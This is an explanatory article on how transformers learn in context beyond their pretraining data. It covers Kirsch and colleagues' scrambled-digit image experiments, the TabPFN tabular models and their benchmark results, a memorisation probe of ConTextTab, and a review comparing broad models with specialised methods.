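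The ability to choose a class may make combinations difficult. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* proves that a single layer of linear attention, which cannot choose, can handle weight vectors between the subspaces it was pretrained on. A deeper transformer's ability to choose makes it more accurate on familiar functions but can also lead it to treat a combination as one class or the other.

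### From scrambled digits to clothing

Kirsch and colleagues set themselves a more ambitious target, which was to pretrain a transformer on one set of images and have it learn to classify entirely different ones from examples. Few suitable image collections exist, so they manufactured tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

1. Draw a random matrix and multiply every image by it. Each new pixel is then a random mixture of all the old ones, and a person would see only noise.
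2. Shuffle the ten labels, so that all images of a 3 might now have the label 7.
3. Show the transformer a series of these images with their labels and have it predict the label of the next one.
4. Repeat with other matrices and shuffles.

With few tasks, the transformer can memorise what every scrambled digit looks like and which label it has. Its accuracy is high from the first image and doesn't improve with examples. With more tasks, it uses the examples to recognise which scrambling was applied, and it improves only on tasks from pretraining. With enough tasks, at least 8,192 in these experiments, a large enough model starts to learn new scramblings from the examples. For comparison, Kirsch and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers that saw one image at a time. The number of tasks these classifiers could fit grew only in proportion to their size, and they never generalised to new ones.

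The transformer could also learn from other image collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after 99 examples; guessing would get about 10% right. All the pretrained models were trained only on scrambled digits. "Gradient descent" means training a network from scratch on the 99 examples. VSML is an earlier system whose design forces many parts of the network to share a learning rule.

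| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent | VSML | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 73.7 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 25.4 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62.2 | 50.8 | 68.5 | 28.1 |
| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4 | 37.9 | 54.7 | 18.1 |
| Photographs of objects (CIFAR10) | 19.4 | 14.8 | 24.1 | 12.1 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 14.6 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 11.1 |

The transformer pretrained on digits did as well on clothing as one pretrained on clothing. This is among the best evidence for a learner that works well beyond its pretraining data, though the results on photographs and house numbers show that such a learner can do little with 99 examples of difficult images.

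A general learning procedure can still be simple. Nearest-neighbour lookup would also transfer to all of these image collections, because it needs only a measure of how similar two images are, and random mixing of pixels roughly preserves the distances between them. The published comparison doesn't include nearest-neighbour lookup, but it does include a test with random inputs and random labels, on which the transformer scored 100 per cent. No learner could do that on new inputs, so the test presumably repeats inputs from the prompt and measures how well the model remembers them.

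Across architectures, the amount of memory available for the prompt predicted performance better than parameter count did. An LSTM compresses the whole prompt into a fixed-size state, whereas a transformer keeps vectors for every position in every layer, so its memory grows with the prompt. This helps explain the LSTM's poor results in the table.

Memorising also seemed to help learning get started. Training often stalled for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one case, before the loss dropped sharply. Kirsch and colleagues eliminated the stall by using the same label order in a fraction of the training data, which gave the model something easy to memorise. The model still learned the general method.

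Prior knowledge helped with the harder images. When Kirsch and colleagues gave the transformer features from a network already trained on photographs, instead of pixels, its accuracy on photographs of objects rose to about 45 per cent with 100 examples, although the transformer itself had seen only digits in pretraining. The extra accuracy came from specialised knowledge about photographs, which no general learning rule could have extracted from 100 examples. In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023), Kirsch and colleagues applied random mixing to recorded experience from control problems, and the resulting agents could learn robotic control problems that were not in their pretraining data.

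### Learning from real tables

The strongest practical case for broad in-context learning comes from tables, such as a hospital's patient records or a bank's loans. TabPFN, a family of transformers from Prior Labs, takes a table of completed rows as its prompt and predicts a missing column for new rows. It is pretrained on artificial tables generated by a program. The first version handled 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The current version, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), handles a million rows and 6,000 columns.

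TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 ordinary tabular datasets. It leads AutoGluon, an automatic system that tunes and combines many conventional models for each dataset, by 130 Elo points, which means it wins about two comparisons in three. It also takes only a fifth of the time. On tabular data, a pretrained in-context learner has overtaken the general-purpose algorithms that practitioners relied on for decades.

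Its advantage shrinks when the new rows differ systematically from the examples. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) compared three tabular transformers, including TabPFN-2.6, with eight conventional methods on 142 datasets. In some datasets, the test rows came from a group missing from the examples, such as a different hospital. In others, they came from a later period. The transformers clearly won on half of the datasets, at least one of them matched the best conventional method on another 20 per cent, and they clearly lost on 42.

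The transformers seemed to lose on many kinds of data, but several of these kinds overlapped. For instance, more than half of the datasets with a time split had over 100,000 rows. When Purucker and colleagues separated the effects statistically, only large size and grouped data remained significant. Several of these researchers work at Prior Labs or helped build the transformers they tested, so they had little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses.

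TabPFN-3.5 came out three months later and ranks first overall on the same benchmark. Tuned conventional neural networks still lead on large, grouped and time-split data, but TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of them on grouped and time-split datasets with up to 100,000 rows. (For some grouped datasets, Prior Labs let its models see which group each row belonged to, which the benchmark normally hides.) The developers made the artificial pretraining tables more like the difficult cases, with more columns, more categories and test rows from new groups. They also made the model larger and changed how it encodes its inputs, so the improvement can't all come from the data. Still, they addressed the model's weaknesses partly by including similar cases in pretraining, much as researchers had done with linear regression.

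Some of TabPFN's generality comes from its design rather than from what it learned. Garg and colleagues' network did badly when all the inputs tripled in size. TabPFN-3.5 rescales each column by its spread and also records how each value ranks among the example rows. Taking the logarithm of every income in a column doesn't change those ranks.

Its success is unlikely to come from memorised answers, because its pretraining tables are artificial. Some competing models use real tables. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) tested one of these, SAP's ConTextTab, after further training on known datasets. They included the query row in the prompt once for each possible answer, labelled with that answer. Such a prompt gives no clue about the right answer, so a preference for it must come from the weights. They compared the results with those of the original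 model, in case some rows were easy to guess.

ConTextTab showed moderate signs of memorisation in eight of ten tasks. The best score for telling training rows from other rows was 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the training was set up to encourage memorisation, using a single dataset and the same prompts for up to 500 passes. With several datasets and randomly chosen rows, only one task still showed signs of memorisation, and only after ten passes, whereas such models are normally trained for two to five. ConTextTab can therefore memorise rows, but ordinary training seems to do little to encourage this.

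*The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, finds no evidence that broad models have in general replaced specialised methods. However, its criticism is aimed at language models that receive tables, graphs or molecules as text. Their results can depend heavily on wording. In one study, changing only how the text described a graph changed accuracy by 4.8 to 61.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Some of their successes on tables may also reflect benchmark data they saw in training.

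The review treats TabPFN as a strong general-purpose baseline that language models should have to beat. According to the review, TabPFN's assumptions come mainly from the artificial tasks it was pretrained on, whereas specialised networks have assumptions built into their architecture. The same model can therefore handle quite different tasks, such as forecasting over time, once someone has arranged the data as a table.
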